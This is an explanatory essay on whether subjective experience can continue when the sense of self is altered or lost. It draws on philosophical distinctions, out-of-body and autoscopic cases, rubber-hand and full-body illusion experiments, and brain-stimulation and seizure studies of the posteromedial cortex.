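# The sense of self and subjective experience: can one be altered or lost while the other remains?

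## What is meant by a sense of self, and what by subjective experience?

The sense of self is a person's consciousness of herself as herself, including awareness of being in a certain place, having a particular body, thinking her own thoughts and having a past. Subjective experience is broader and includes everything that feels some way to the person undergoing it, from a toothache to the sight of a red box. The two occur together so reliably in ordinary waking life that many philosophers and scientists have thought the sense of self is part of all experience. But patients with certain neurological and psychiatric conditions describe drastic changes in their sense of self, as do some people who take psychedelic drugs, meditate or dream. Over the past two decades, researchers have used such reports to ask whether experience can continue when the sense of self is altered or lost.

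The neurologist Blanke (2004), in *Out of body experiences and their neural basis*, quotes a typical case. A person about to fall asleep in bed suddenly had the impression of being "at the ceiling level looking down at my body in the bed". The person was startled and frightened, and a moment later felt back in the bed. About one person in ten has had an out-of-body experience, which Blanke defines as feeling located outside one's body, seeing the world from that elevated position, and seeing one's own body from there.

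The woman's felt location and viewpoint changed, and she felt separate from her body. She still had a visual experience of the room, and she felt fright that she took as her own. She also still recognised the body in the bed as hers, though the report doesn't make clear whether it felt like hers or only looked like it. She could remember the episode and talk about it. Her experience therefore never stopped, while her sense of self changed in some respects but not in others. To say which, we need more careful definitions than everyday language offers.

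### Subjective experience

Philosophers call subjective experience phenomenal consciousness. They usually explain it with a formula that Thomas Nagel made famous in 1974, which says that a mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for its subject to be in it. Guillot (2016), in *I Me Mine*, illustrates this with honeysuckle. Smelling the flower represents the same fact as the sentence "honeysuckle has a sweet smell", but it also affects how the person smelling it feels, while the mere existence of the sentence doesn't affect how anyone feels.

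Phenomenal consciousness differs from what the philosopher Ned Block calls access consciousness, the availability of content for reasoning and action. *The No-Report Paradigm* (Duman, Ehmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of skilled driving, in which a person can take in the road and respond to it without experiencing it. Phenomenal consciousness also doesn't require being awake, since someone who dreams of falling has an experience of falling. Wakefulness, dreaming and sedation are global states of consciousness, which are overall conditions of a person, and very different experiences can occur within each.

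### Three things called a self

In one sense, a self is whatever has the experiences. Metaphysicians disagree about what that is, and Guillot lists some of their answers. Descartes held that it was a mental substance. Eric Olson and Paul Snowdon say it is a living animal. Derek Parfit says it is a part of the animal, typically the brain or some of it. Barry Dainton and Christopher Peacocke say it is a causal system able to produce experiences. Dan Zahavi and Kenneth Williford defend a much thinner view, on which the self, or at least its most basic form, is the experience itself or some feature of it. We cannot tell from a report of floating near the ceiling which of these views is right. If Olson is right, the person in Blanke's case was an animal that lay in bed while having an experience as of being somewhere else.

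Psychologists and neuroscientists often use "sense of self" to mean self-representation, which is information in a person's brain about that person, including her body, location, actions and history. She need not experience any of it. For example, a person standing in a queue shifts her weight many times a minute to keep her balance. This requires a running estimate of where her limbs are, but she barely notices any of it.

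The sense of self, or self-consciousness, is usually defined as consciousness of oneself *as oneself*. A woman who sees a tired-looking person in a shop mirror, without realising that she is looking at herself, is conscious of herself but not self-conscious in this sense. Millière (2020), in *The varieties of selflessness*, adds that self-consciousness has to be part of what the experience is like, and not just a cause of it. A desire for ice cream of which someone is unaware, for example, may make her feel hungry without itself being part of her experience. Self-representation could likewise affect experience without being part of it, so evidence that the brain is processing information about the self does not yet show that a person has a sense of self at that moment.

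None of this assumes that a self exists for her to be conscious of, and Millière stays neutral on whether one does. The sense of self might resemble an illusion, in which a person mistakes some real thing for a self, or a hallucination, in which nothing is there. In either case she would still experience a sense of self, and could lose it. Gottlob Frege wrote that there is no experience without someone who has it. That may well be true, but it doesn't imply a sense of self, because the person who has the experience might be wholly unaware of herself.

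### Forms of self-consciousness

Even the phrase "consciousness of oneself as oneself" can mean different things. David Hume reported in the eighteenth century that when he looked into himself he found only particular perceptions, such as heat or cold, light or shade, and never a self. Most philosophers who now believe that self-consciousness is present in all experience would agree with him that there is no separate quality of selfhood alongside, say, the taste of coffee and the noise of the street. They mean something else by "self-consciousness", but they don't all mean the same thing, so Millière divides the notion into six.

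- Cognitive self-consciousness is thinking of oneself as oneself. On the bus a woman realises that she has left her keys at home.
- Spatial self-consciousness is consciousness of one's location, relative to the things one perceives, as one's own. She sees the kettle as standing a little to the right of her.
- The sense of bodily ownership is consciousness of one's body or a part of it as one's own. The ankle that itches feels like her ankle.
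- The sense of bodily agency is consciousness of one's bodily actions as one's own. She raises her arm to wave, and this feels different from having a doctor lift it.
- The sense of mental ownership is consciousness of one's mental states as one's own. Her nervousness before an exam is present to her as *her* nervousness.
- The sense of mental agency is consciousness of one's mental actions as one's own. She works out a sum in her head, whereas the tune that has been going round there since breakfast came by itself.

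We always see things arranged around a point of origin, a "here" from which the kettle is to the right. In spatial self-consciousness, a person also takes this point to be the place where she is. A point of view alone is not enough for this, because someone watching a film of a street can follow what lies to the left and right of the camera's position without taking herself to be standing there.

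Bodily and mental ownership are also easy to confuse, because an itch involves both a body part and a sensation. If my ankle itches, bodily ownership is feeling the ankle as mine, while mental ownership is feeling the itching as mine. Millière complains that the philosopher Shaun Gallagher's much-cited "sense of ownership" covers both without separating them.

It is far from settled whether all six exist. People can judge that an arm or a thought is theirs, but the dispute is over whether they also have a distinctive experience of its being theirs, beyond that judgement and the plain sensation. Millière leaves this open and asks whether such an experience, if it exists, is ever missing. He also allows that the list may be incomplete. Pride and shame, for instance, involve a consciousness of oneself that does not seem to reduce to any of the six.

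Researchers who study out-of-body experiences tend to use slightly different distinctions. They divide bodily self-consciousness into body ownership, self-location (the experience of being at a particular place) and the first-person perspective (the point and direction from which one seems to perceive the world). Normally all three are centred on the body. In the ceiling case, self-location and perspective moved up together, away from the body that the person saw and called her own.

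The narrative self is the sense of being a person with a history, traits and plans. Lindström, in *Experience without self*, lists the sense of being a continuous person through time alongside such things as having a body and being in control of one's actions. In Millière's scheme, the narrative self would mostly come under cognitive self-consciousness, since it consists largely of thoughts about oneself. One part of it can be lost while others remain. Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts (2025), in *Self, Me, or I?*, point to patients with amnesia or Alzheimer's disease who have lost their recent memories but can still describe their personality and their relationships with other people.

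Writers often contrast the narrative self with a "minimal self", but the second term is confusing because they use it in different senses. Gallagher introduced it in 2000 for a form of self-experience that comes before any story or reflection. For example, if someone pushes my arm, I feel that I am the one moving, even though I did not cause the movement. *Bodyless Presence* (2026), a paper on immersive video, compares this with the account that Blanke and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger gave in 2009. Their minimal self is bodily and spatial, and consists of identification with a body, a location and a first-person perspective. For Zahavi, the minimal self is only the subjectivity of experience. Tirumalasetti (2026), in *Who am I?*, follows Zahavi in describing it as a first-person perspective with a sense of "for-me-ness". Suppose a man dreams that he has no body and is nowhere in particular.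 He has lost his minimal self in Blanke and Metzinger's sense, but in Zahavi's sense he keeps it as long as he experiences anything.

### For-me-ness, me-ness and mineness

Philosophers have used "for-me-ness" more or less interchangeably with several other terms. Guillot found seven such expressions in one passage by Gallagher and Zahavi, including "mineness", "first-personal character" and "pre-reflective self-awareness". She argues that using them interchangeably mixes up three ideas.

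A woman's headache has a particular quality, such as throbbing behind the left eye. Apart from this quality, the headache is present to her as it is to nobody else. Her doctor can know all about it, but only she is aware of it simply because it exists. This awareness, whose object is the headache, is for-me-ness. In having the headache, she may also be aware of herself, the one who is suffering, which Guillot calls me-ness. Mineness is more demanding still, because it requires her to be aware of the headache *as hers*, and so of the relation between herself and the pain.

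Guillot brings out the difference by writing each as a relation, with *s* for the subject and *x* for the experience:

- for-me-ness: R1(*s*, *x*), the subject is aware of the experience;
- me-ness: R2(*s*, *s*), the subject is aware of herself;
- mineness: R3(*s*, [R1(*s*, *x*)]), the subject is aware of the fact that the experience is for her.

Guillot thinks that for-me-ness does not entail the other two, at least not without further premises. When a table is present to someone, she is aware of the table, but not necessarily of herself. The same should hold for a headache. For-me-ness implies only that the pain appears *to* her, which puts her in the dative, and not that she also appears, which would put her in the accusative. One could close the gap by assuming, with Williford, that the self *is* the experience, since to be aware of the headache would then be to be aware of oneself. But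 this is a substantial claim about what selves are and needs its own defence.

The other inferences are also shakier than they look. Some philosophers hold that experience is transparent, meaning that a person who tries to attend to her experience of a lavender bush finds only the bush. On that view, a pianist could be aware of her own fingers and breathing as she plays, which is a kind of me-ness, without ever being aware of her *experience* of playing. Even mineness may not strictly contain the other two, though it seems to. The visual system needs information about flat surfaces to represent a piano as solid, yet the piano does not look both flat and solid. Similarly, mineness might depend on an awareness of self and of pain that is not itself conscious.

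Millière calls mineness the sense of mental ownership. He deliberately leaves for-me-ness off his list of six forms of self-consciousness. His doctoral thesis, *Self in Mind* (Millière, 2019), had already distinguished consciousness of one's experience from consciousness of oneself, and only the latter counts as self-consciousness in the strict sense. Because of this distinction, some claims that seem contradictory are compatible. A philosopher who says that every experience includes a minimal self-consciousness, meaning for-me-ness, can agree with one who says that some experiences are entirely selfless, meaning that they lack all six of Millière's forms. Philosophers dispute whether for-me-ness is anything more than phenomenal consciousness under another name.

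### Necessary, or only typical?

Universalism, roughly as Millière formulates it, is the view that whenever a subject is conscious she is also self-conscious, and that her self-consciousness is part of what her experience is like. Typicalism is the weaker claim that this is so for healthy adults in ordinary conditions. Each view has a separate version for every form of self-consciousness, so a person can be a universalist about for-me-ness and a typicalist about mineness. There are also versions for combinations of forms, such as the claim that every experience involves either spatial self-consciousness or a sense of bodily ownership.

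Universalism is a claim about every experience, so one clear counterexample refutes it. An ordinary experience can provide one against the version that concerns cognitive self-consciousness, or thinking of oneself as oneself. Millière asks his readers to solve a short equation for *x* and then consider whether they were thinking about themselves while they did it. If they were not, that version of universalism is false. Typicalism allows for exceptions, so a rare one would not refute it.

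A counterexample to universalism must be an experience in which the relevant form of the sense of self is absent, not just altered. The person at the ceiling had an unusual and mistaken sense of where she was, so her case shows that felt location can differ from the body's location. It does not show that anyone can have an experience with no felt location. When a case is offered as a true absence, a universalist can reply that the form was present but faint, unnoticed or forgotten afterwards, or that the person was not phenomenally conscious at the time.

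Millière calls a state partially selfless if it lacks at least one form of self-consciousness but keeps another, and totally selfless if it lacks every form. Even if researchers found a convincing case of loss for each of the six forms, it would not follow that any single experience lacks all six, just as every player on a football team may have missed a match without all of them having missed the same one. A universalist could therefore fall back on the claim that every experience includes at least one form.

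The difference between partial and total loss of the sense of self depends on how many of the six forms exist. If only one does, any experience without it is totally selfless, and if none does, all experience is already selfless. The list could also be too short. *Psychedelic ego-dissolution* argues against Millière that people who report that there was no "I" during a drug experience may still have had a "radically minimal" self-consciousness, a bare awareness of existing, but have been too perplexed to say who existed.

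Reports like that of the person at the ceiling therefore bear on three questions: whether the sense of self can change while experience continues, whether one form of it can vanish, and whether all forms can vanish together. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next.

The answers also matter to neuroscientists who look for the neural correlate of consciousness (NCC). Duman and colleagues quote Christof Koch's definition of the NCC as the "minimal neuronal mechanisms jointly sufficient for any specific conscious experience". The word "specific" distinguishes the NCC from general enabling conditions such as wakefulness. Under this definition, if a disturbance in a brain region changes the sense of self, researchers still have to work out whether that region supports the sense of self in particular or experience of every kind.

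## What happens to experience when people feel outside their own bodies?

Neurologists class the ceiling episode as an autoscopic phenomenon, an experience in which a person sees a second version of her own body in the space around her. These experiences differ in where the person feels herself to be. In *Full-body illusions and minimal phenomenal selfhood* (2009), Blanke and Metzinger compare three of them by body ownership, self-location and first-person perspective. They use "identification" to mean ownership of a whole body, as opposed to a hand or a foot.

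In an autoscopic hallucination, a man at his desk might see himself standing by the window. He still feels located in the chair, sees the room from there, and usually knows that the figure is an illusion. In an out-of-body experience, a person feels located outside the physical body, sees from there, and no longer identifies with that body. The person at the ceiling recognised the body in the bed, but on Blanke and Metzinger's account she no longer felt that she *was* that body and instead identified with an illusory one near the ceiling. People in this state seldom realise that anything is wrong with their perception.

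Heautoscopy lies between these two conditions. The patient sees a double and can't tell which of the two bodies she occupies, or feels that she occupies both.

| | Identifies with | Feels located in | Sees from | Usual site of brain damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoscopic hallucination | physical body | physical body | physical body | right parieto-occipital or temporo-occipital cortex (7 patients) |
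| Heautoscopy | either body, or both | either body, or both | either body, or both | left temporo-parietal cortex (10 patients) |
| Out-of-body experience | illusory body | illusory body | illusory body | right temporo-parietal cortex (12 patients) |

Some patients with heautoscopy switch back and forth between two points of view. Others hear from one place while they see from another. One patient described feeling as if "I were two persons".

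Anzellotti, Onofrj and colleagues (2011), in *Autoscopic phenomena*, describe a 40-year-old primary-school teacher who had seen her double since early adolescence. It stood in front of her at her own height and continued whatever she was doing. When she held something in her right hand, the double held it in its right hand too, unlike a reflection. She said she had access to its thoughts and words, and couldn't say clearly where she herself was. The episodes came daily and lasted less than a minute. They terrified her, and she said they were the reason for two suicide attempts.

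Her doctors recorded her brain's electrical activity during one episode. The episode began with about a second of slow activity over the right central and parietal areas, while her body felt strange. A burst of fast epileptic activity followed, strongest at a right parietal electrode, and at that moment she signalled that the double had appeared. She said afterwards that she had been in two places. As the discharge spread forward, she stared and stopped answering questions, though she later denied that her consciousness had clouded. The double vanished as the discharge ended, after about half a minute. The anti-epileptic drug levetiracetam stopped the episodes for at least the two months her doctors report on.

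### The temporo-parietal junction

Heautoscopy and out-of-body experiences are both linked to the temporo-parietal junction, the area above and behind the ear where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. The evidence that they involve opposite hemispheres is weaker. Blanke and Metzinger located the sites by overlaying the brain damage of small groups of patients, and they acknowledge single cases of each condition after damage to the other hemisphere. The teacher is another exception, since she had heautoscopy with a focus on the right.

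Stimulation can show more directly than damage that a brain region produces an experience. In *Stimulating illusory own-body perceptions* (2002), Blanke and colleagues applied current to the right angular gyrus, part of this area, in a 43-year-old woman they were evaluating for epilepsy treatment. "I see myself lying in bed, from above," she told them, as Swissinfo reported. The team could bring the experience back by stimulating again.

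Stimulating the same site also made the woman feel that she was falling or sinking into the bed, and that her legs were coming towards her upper body, according to HealthDay's *Out-of-Body Experiences Really Are In Your Head*. The sensations of movement came at weaker currents than the out-of-body experience did. The stimulation therefore disturbed her sense of balance, of her limbs and of where she was. Blanke and colleagues concluded that out-of-body experiences may occur when the brain fails to combine information from the body with information from the balance organs. This was a single patient with epilepsy, and current can spread to neighbouring tissue, but the repetition makes coincidence unlikely.

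### How conflicting signals could move the self

The brain has to estimate the body's position from several kinds of signal, because nobody perceives it directly. Vision shows the room and the body. Touch registers pressure on the skin, proprioception registers the posture of the limbs, and the vestibular organs in the inner ear register gravity and the movement of the head. These signals normally agree. When a woman lies on her back in bed, she feels the mattress under her, her inner ears register gravity pulling her toward it, and she sees the ceiling above her.

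According to Blanke's explanation, two things can go wrong when a seizure disrupts the brain area that combines signals from touch, posture, sight and balance. Touch and posture may stop matching the sight of the body, so that the brain has two incompatible estimates of where the body is, and the person seems to see a second one. If the balance signals are also disturbed, her felt height and orientation no longer match the room she sees, and she may feel that she is floating, or facing down when she is facing up. The brain then settles on a location that fits the disturbed signals, and she experiences herself as being there and seeing from that position.

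If this is right, disturbed balance should accompany a displaced self but not the mere sight of a double. Anzellotti and colleagues found this pattern in the literature, with vestibular disturbance prominent in out-of-body experiences, present in heautoscopy and absent in autoscopic hallucinations. The explanation accounts less well for what people see. Disturbed balance might make someone feel that she is near the ceiling, but her eyes receive no light from that angle, so her brain would have to construct the view of the bed from memory or imagination. The account doesn't explain in any detail how this happens.

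Researchers can also create such conflicts on purpose. Ren, Gui-Bordeianu and Blanke (2026), in *Body in memory*, sort the methods by what they mainly change. A mismatch between vision and touch mostly affects which body a person identifies with, while one between vision and balance mostly affects where they feel they are and where they seem to be looking from. Researchers can also use signals from inside the body. If a virtual body flashes in time with a participant's heartbeat, the participant starts to identify with it and feel nearer to it.

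### Rubber hands and virtual bodies

The simplest of these experiments is the rubber hand illusion, which Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen published in 1998. A participant puts one hand on a table behind a screen, and the experimenter places a rubber hand in view beside it. The experimenter then brushes both hands at the same time and in the same place on each. After a while, many participants seem to feel the touch on the rubber hand, and some say it feels like their own. In the control condition, the experimenter strokes the two hands out of sync.

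Limanowski (2014), in *What can body ownership illusions tell us about minimal phenomenal selfhood?*, explains the effect as the brain resolving a conflict between where the participant sees a touch and where she feels it. The brain shifts the felt position of her hand towards the seen one, provided that the seen object could plausibly be her hand in both appearance and posture.

*The rubber hand illusion questionnaire* lists three main ways researchers measure the rubber hand illusion. Participants may rate statements such as "I felt as if the rubber hand were my hand". They may also point to where they feel their hidden hand to be, which reveals any shift towards the rubber hand, called proprioceptive drift. In the third method, the experimenter threatens the rubber hand and records how much the participant's skin sweats.

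The effects vary a good deal with the measure. Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020), in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*, ran an unusually large study in which 124 of the participants received no hint about what to expect. On a scale from −3 to +3, these participants rated the illusion statements 0.9 on average after synchronous stroking and −0.7 after asynchronous stroking, a difference of 0.89 standard deviations. The corresponding drifts were 0.93 cm and 0.38 cm, a difference of only 0.20 standard deviations. Roel Lesur, Turmo Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *Researching Body Perception*, warn against treating drift as an objective measure of ownership, because it correlates only weakly with what people report and sometimes occurs without any change in ownership. They also note that a once-famous finding, that the real hand grows colder during the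 illusion, did not replicate.

Even people who have the illusion don't feel that the rubber hand is fully theirs. In *Novel method for rubber hand illusion strength measurement*, Litwin, Kubik and Longo (2025) asked participants to arrange pictures of bodily experiences on a screen, including a numb "dead" hand, a muscle cramp and an empty glove, with similar experiences close together. The researchers used these arrangements to build a scale of embodiment, on which the synchronously stroked rubber hand came 56 to 60 per cent of the way up. The illusion may still affect sensation. In *Body ownership gates tactile awareness by reshaping the somatosensory functional connectivity* (2025), participants who had just had the illusion rated touches as stronger on the fake hand and weaker on the real one.

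Someone who feels that a rubber hand is hers still feels that she is sitting at the table. To change where people felt they were, researchers had to extend the method to the whole body, which two groups did in 2007.

Bigna Lenggenhager and colleagues, including Blanke and Metzinger, placed a camera about two metres behind a standing participant and sent the picture to a head-mounted display, so that he saw his own back in front of him. An experimenter stroked his back, and he saw the stroking either as it happened or out of sync. When the stroking was synchronous, participants reported in a questionnaire that the body in front felt like theirs. To measure self-location, the experimenters moved them away and asked them to walk back to where they had stood. They stopped too far forward, towards where they had seen the body. A mannequin worked as well as the participant's own image, but a rectangular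 block had little or no effect.

Henrik Ehrsson used a similar setup but touched the participant's chest, out of the camera's view, while making matching movements just in front of the camera. The participant saw his own back and felt strokes on his chest that seemed to come from where he was looking. He felt that he was sitting behind his body, where the camera was, and identified less with the body he saw. Asynchronous movements again served as the control.

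Lenggenhager's participants thus felt themselves move forwards into the body they saw, while Ehrsson's felt themselves move backwards out of it. Blanke and Metzinger point out that in both cases participants felt located where they *saw* the stroking. In Lenggenhager's version, this felt location also differed from their viewpoint, since they kept looking from behind while feeling drawn towards the body in front. Blanke and Metzinger mention a patient who similarly, under electrical brain stimulation, saw the world from his body's position but felt that he was about two metres behind it.

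This depends partly on what "self-location" means. *The Sense of 1PP-Location Contributes to Shaping the Perceived Self-location* notes that researchers often take "where am I?" to mean "where is my body?", although it could also mean "where am I looking from?". The walking task probably measures the first better than the second.

Neither experiment produced a full out-of-body experience. Participants did not feel that they were floating or mistake the illusion for reality. Blanke and Metzinger compare the result to heautoscopy, in which people feel pulled between two places.

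### Separating location from ownership in the brain

In 2011, Silvio Ionta and colleagues tested the full-body illusion in a brain scanner. According to *Common Recruitment of Angular Gyrus in Episodic Autobiographical Memory and Bodily Self-Consciousness*, 22 healthy men lay on their backs and watched a virtual body receive the same strokes that a robot was giving them. They identified more with the virtual body when the strokes were synchronous. About half felt that they were looking up at it, and the other half felt that they were looking down at it, even though they too were lying on their backs. Activity at the temporo-parietal junction changed with where the men felt they were, and the change depended on whether they felt they were looking up or down. The team also examined nine patients whose brain damage had disturbed their sense of location, and found that the damage centred on the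 same region.

In 2015 Arvid Guterstam and colleagues used a version of Ehrsson's illusion to make people in a scanner feel that they were in different parts of the room. The team could work out a participant's felt location from patterns of activity in the hippocampus and in posterior cingulate, retrosplenial and intraparietal cortex. Ownership of the body was associated mainly with activity in premotor and intraparietal cortex. The posterior cingulate appeared to link felt location and ownership. It lies next to the precuneus, where stimulation can also disturb the bodily self. *Human self and Neurosurgery* (2025), a review from Geneva, likewise concludes that location and ownership rely on partly distinct circuits, with balance signals mattering more for location. However, the brain areas involved overlap, and felt location and ownership usually change together.

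Brain activity seen in a scanner might accompany the illusion without causing it, so de Boer, Johnston and colleagues (2020), in *A causal role for the right angular gyrus*, tried to strengthen the illusion by passing a weak current through the scalp over that region. Their 35 healthy volunteers watched a live three-dimensional projection of a virtual body and said how far they felt displaced towards it. The average was about 70 cm. A few reports were of nearly two metres, and 17 per cent were of no displacement. People reported more displacement under real than under sham stimulation, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was being given. Real stimulation also made them slower at a task that required imagining themselves in another position. These results fit the 2002 case, although current passed through the scalp spreads out and can't target the angular gyrus alone, as an electrode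 on the brain can.

### Could suggestion explain the illusions?

Volunteers in these experiments can often guess what the experimenter hopes to find, because stroking a rubber hand in time with their own hidden hand suggests the expected result. Lush and colleagues argue that this suggestion may cause much of the effect that others attribute to the senses.

Some people, when given a hypnotic suggestion that their arm is too stiff to bend or that a fly is buzzing nearby, have a vivid experience of it that seems to happen by itself. Lush and colleagues call this ability to change one's experience phenomenological control. It differs from pretending because the experience really changes. They think people also use it outside hypnosis, without realising, to meet the demands of a situation.

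Among the study's 353 participants, more hypnotisable people reported a stronger rubber hand illusion. Hypnotisability accounted for 9 per cent of the variation in reports but only 2 per cent of the variation in drift. People who expected the illusion also reported more of it. The team tried to show causation by telling some participants to expect the illusion from asynchronous stroking, but these participants evidently didn't believe what they were told, so the evidence remained correlational.

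In *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data. Hypnotisable people also gave higher ratings in the control condition, and agreed more with a statement about an unrelated visual hallucination. When the researchers subtracted the control ratings, the link with hypnotisability disappeared. The least hypnotisable quarter of participants still reported the illusion after synchronous stroking. Earlier studies had also found that the illusion fades as the delay between seen and felt touch grows, and disappears beyond 200 to 300 milliseconds. Some neurons that combine vision and touch have the same time limit, and it is hard to see why an effect of suggestion would have it too.

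Lush and Seth (2022) replied to Ehrsson's group that the subtraction assumes what it is meant to show. Participants expect more from synchronous than from asynchronous stroking, so the control condition doesn't hold expectation constant. Hypnotisable people could meet that expectation by having the experience, and others by giving the answer they think is wanted. Lush and Seth also looked separately at the statement about ownership, which had drawn much less agreement than the statements about touch. Their model predicted clear agreement only from the most hypnotisable 31 per cent. Lush, Seth and Dienes (2021), in *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions*, had already raised the same concern about indirect measures such as drift.

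Their point about ownership is serious, since many studies average ownership ratings with ratings of the touch statements. The explanation of the null result is less persuasive because it requires genuine experience in some people and mere compliance in others to produce differences of about the same size. Slater and Ehrsson (2022) analysed the data further and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*. By 2026, Roel Lesur and colleagues regarded the criticism as answered.

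Newer experiments suggest that this conclusion is premature, at least for drift. In *Trust me, you are there*, Frisco, Bruno and colleagues (2026) showed 81 people a virtual hand to the right of their real one. They told participants that they would move the real hand towards the virtual one, but put it back in the same place. Participants then felt their hand to be further to the right than after truthful instructions, but the virtual hand did not feel more like their own. Their sense of owning it increased only after two minutes of matching sight and touch. This supports the sensory explanation of ownership, but not decisively, because the false instructions were about position and did not suggest ownership, and there was no asynchronous condition for comparison.

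Litwin and colleagues compared the illusion with a suggestion from a hypnotisability test that one's arm can't move. The rubber hand shifted further from being a mere object than the immobile arm did from being a normal limb. But losing control of an arm is a different experience from gaining a hand, and participants had read statements about ownership before they arranged the pictures. A more direct test would be to ask highly suggestible people to feel more ownership after asynchronous stroking than after synchronous stroking, the reverse of the usual effect. *Reversing the rubber hand illusion with demand characteristics and phenomenological control*, a 2025 preprint, sets out such a test for people in the top tenth of the scale.

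The best evidence against an explanation based only on suggestion may come from the full-body illusion. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment that used flashing patterns to keep participants from consciously seeing the stroking. Identification and self-location still changed, and the changes depended on whether the stroking was synchronous. Participants are unlikely to have been responding to a hint they had not noticed.

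Which side is right has only limited bearing on whether the sense of self can change while experience goes on. If a hypnotisable woman comes to feel that a rubber hand is hers because she expects to, her sense of ownership has still changed. Her report would be worthless as evidence only if she were complying, saying she felt this when she did not. The objection hardly applies to the neurological cases, such as the teacher whose double came and went with an epileptic discharge.

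### How much of the self is left?

Blanke and Metzinger used both the patients and the illusions to ask what is the least a person needs to experience being someone. They call this experience minimal phenomenal selfhood, their bodily and spatial version of the minimal self. They propose that it needs all three of its components (identification, location and perspective) and nothing more, though they allow that one of the three might turn out to be unnecessary.

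On one view, minimal selfhood includes a weak, purely geometrical perspective, which is the point from which a scene is laid out. In a strong perspective, a person also represents herself as directed at something, such as a door she is looking at. Thinking "I am looking at the door" also requires a concept of oneself. On this view, the rubber hand illusion leaves minimal selfhood intact because the participant keeps her whole body, her place and her viewpoint. Heautoscopy and out-of-body experiences change minimal selfhood but don't abolish it. In heautoscopy, it may even briefly occur twice in one person.

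The list leaves out agency, although many philosophers had thought that a self must at least feel able to act. Lenggenhager's participants came to identify with a virtual body while they stood still and someone stroked them. De Boer's study gives some support for leaving agency out. In the first session, 24 of the 35 volunteers described a loss of control during the displacement, and around 15 on average agreed with the statements about identifying with the virtual body. But a person who has controlled a body all her life still feels able to move when she stands still for a few minutes. The illusions show that someone can identify with a new body without first acting through it, but they don't show that she could do so with no sense of agency at all.

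Limanowski concludes that the illusions affect only some features of minimal selfhood. He borrows William James's distinction between the "me", the features that a person ascribes to herself, and the "I", the subject of experience. A participant who feels that she looks like a mannequin, or stands a metre further forward, has revised her "me". It doesn't follow that she identifies with anything new at the most basic level, where she has the sense that "I *am* this". The full-body illusion might involve only the part of the body that the experimenter strokes. Limanowski supports this view with a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its model of the body when the predictions fail. Details such as appearance or position are the easiest to revise, and the calm with which participants accept the illusion suggests that nothing more fundamental has changed.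 He thinks an illusion of *being someone else* would be a different matter.

Blanke and Metzinger held in 2009 that people in out-of-body experiences always identify with some illusory body. By 2013, as Limanowski reports, Metzinger had come to think that a minimal self may not require explicit experience of a body. Some people describe out-of-body experiences, and some dreams, in which they have no body and are only a point of view in space. If they are right, the sense of bodily ownership can disappear while self-location and perspective remain. These experiences would then be partially selfless and would refute universalism about bodily ownership. But a person absorbed in the sight of herself from above might have a vague sense of a body and not notice it.

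In ordinary cases, people still experience a self, even when it seems to have moved to the ceiling or into a virtual body. These cases show that the sense of location, viewpoint and ownership can separate from the physical body and sometimes from one another. Heautoscopy comes closest to removing the sense of location, since some patients can't say where they are. Yet even the teacher, who was terrified by the experience, described being in two places at once rather than being nowhere or no one.

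## What do brain stimulation, seizures and injuries do to the self and to experience?

Brain scans can show that activity in a region accompanies a change in the sense of self, but not whether it causes the change. Researchers can learn more by interfering with the region and asking the person what changes. If a second of current at one spot makes a woman feel that she is floating every time, and pretending to apply the current never does, then the current must be causing the feeling, either at that spot or somewhere connected to it. Seizures and injuries give similar evidence, although researchers don't control where they occur.

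Much of the newer evidence comes from the posteromedial cortex, the inner rear surface of the brain's hemispheres, which includes the precuneus, the posterior cingulate and the retrosplenial cortex. Part of it belongs to the default mode network, regions that are active together when people rest or think about themselves. Researchers long knew the posteromedial cortex mainly from scans. It lies in the cleft between the hemispheres, where stimulation through the skull hardly reaches, and strokes seldom damage it because arteries from both the front and the back of the brain supply it.

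### How doctors stimulate the brain

Before operating on some people with epilepsy, surgeons implant electrodes to find out where the seizures begin. They choose the positions on medical grounds alone. While the patient is awake, a clinician passes current between two neighbouring contacts on an electrode and asks what it feels like. A burst typically lasts one or two seconds, with 50 pulses a second and a current of 2 to 10 milliamps. The clinician also runs sham trials, which follow the same routine without any current.

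Lyu, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization*, describe 18 years of this work at Stanford University. They discarded any report that came during seizure activity, did not recur when they stimulated the same site again, did not grow with the current, or was also given in a sham trial. Patients gave reports in only 3 of 1,837 sham trials. Sham trials guard against suggestion better than asynchronous stroking does in the rubber hand illusion, because a volunteer can see whether two strokes match, while a patient has no obvious way of telling whether current is flowing.

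The method is also limited because all the patients have epilepsy, each has electrodes in only a few places, and the activity a current sets off can spread to other regions.

### The patient in the pilot's chair

*Altered sense of self during seizures in the posteromedial cortex* (Parvizi, Braga and colleagues, 2021) describes a man in his twenties whose epileptic seizures began in the right posterior cingulate cortex and usually lasted less than 30 seconds. During one, he said, "the system I know as 'myself' leaves my body". It seemed to him that two parts of his brain were talking to each other while a third part, which he considered "me", listened. He no longer counted the talking parts as himself, and compared hearing them to hearing a different person inside his head.

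He also lost track of where his body was. The directions of space seemed to rotate, as if he were falling every way at once. If he was standing, he felt unsteady and afraid, and tried to reach a wall or a piece of furniture. Sometimes he dropped a pen to see which way was down. In *Deep posteromedial cortical rhythm in dissociation* (Vesuna, Kauvar and colleagues, 2020), the same man recalls throwing a blanket over his body to test whether he could feel it. He knew that he didn't consider a part of his body to be him when he couldn't feel it, and he recalls that "immediately my legs were no longer a part of me".

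He stayed alert throughout these episodes and could usually keep talking. He saw the pen, understood what its fall meant and used it to reorient himself. He remembered things people had told or shown him during a seizure, and gave long, specific descriptions afterwards. So there is little doubt that he was having experiences and knew something was wrong.

His sense of self had changed in several ways. Some of his thoughts no longer felt like his own, he felt little control over what was happening, and at least once he disowned his legs. But he still identified with the listener. Vesuna and colleagues quote him as saying, "What I considered me shrank to this other part of me."

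Parvizi's team produced the same feelings by electrically stimulating the site where the seizures began and the matching site on the left, where no seizures began. Stimulating the patient's temporal lobes, insula or medial frontal cortex had no such effect. He said he felt like a pilot pulled out of "the pilot's chair" who could still see all the gauges. When Parvizi asked whether he was floating in space, he answered, "No. I was floating more in myself." He thought he could have taken back control if he had wanted to, which he couldn't do at the height of a seizure.

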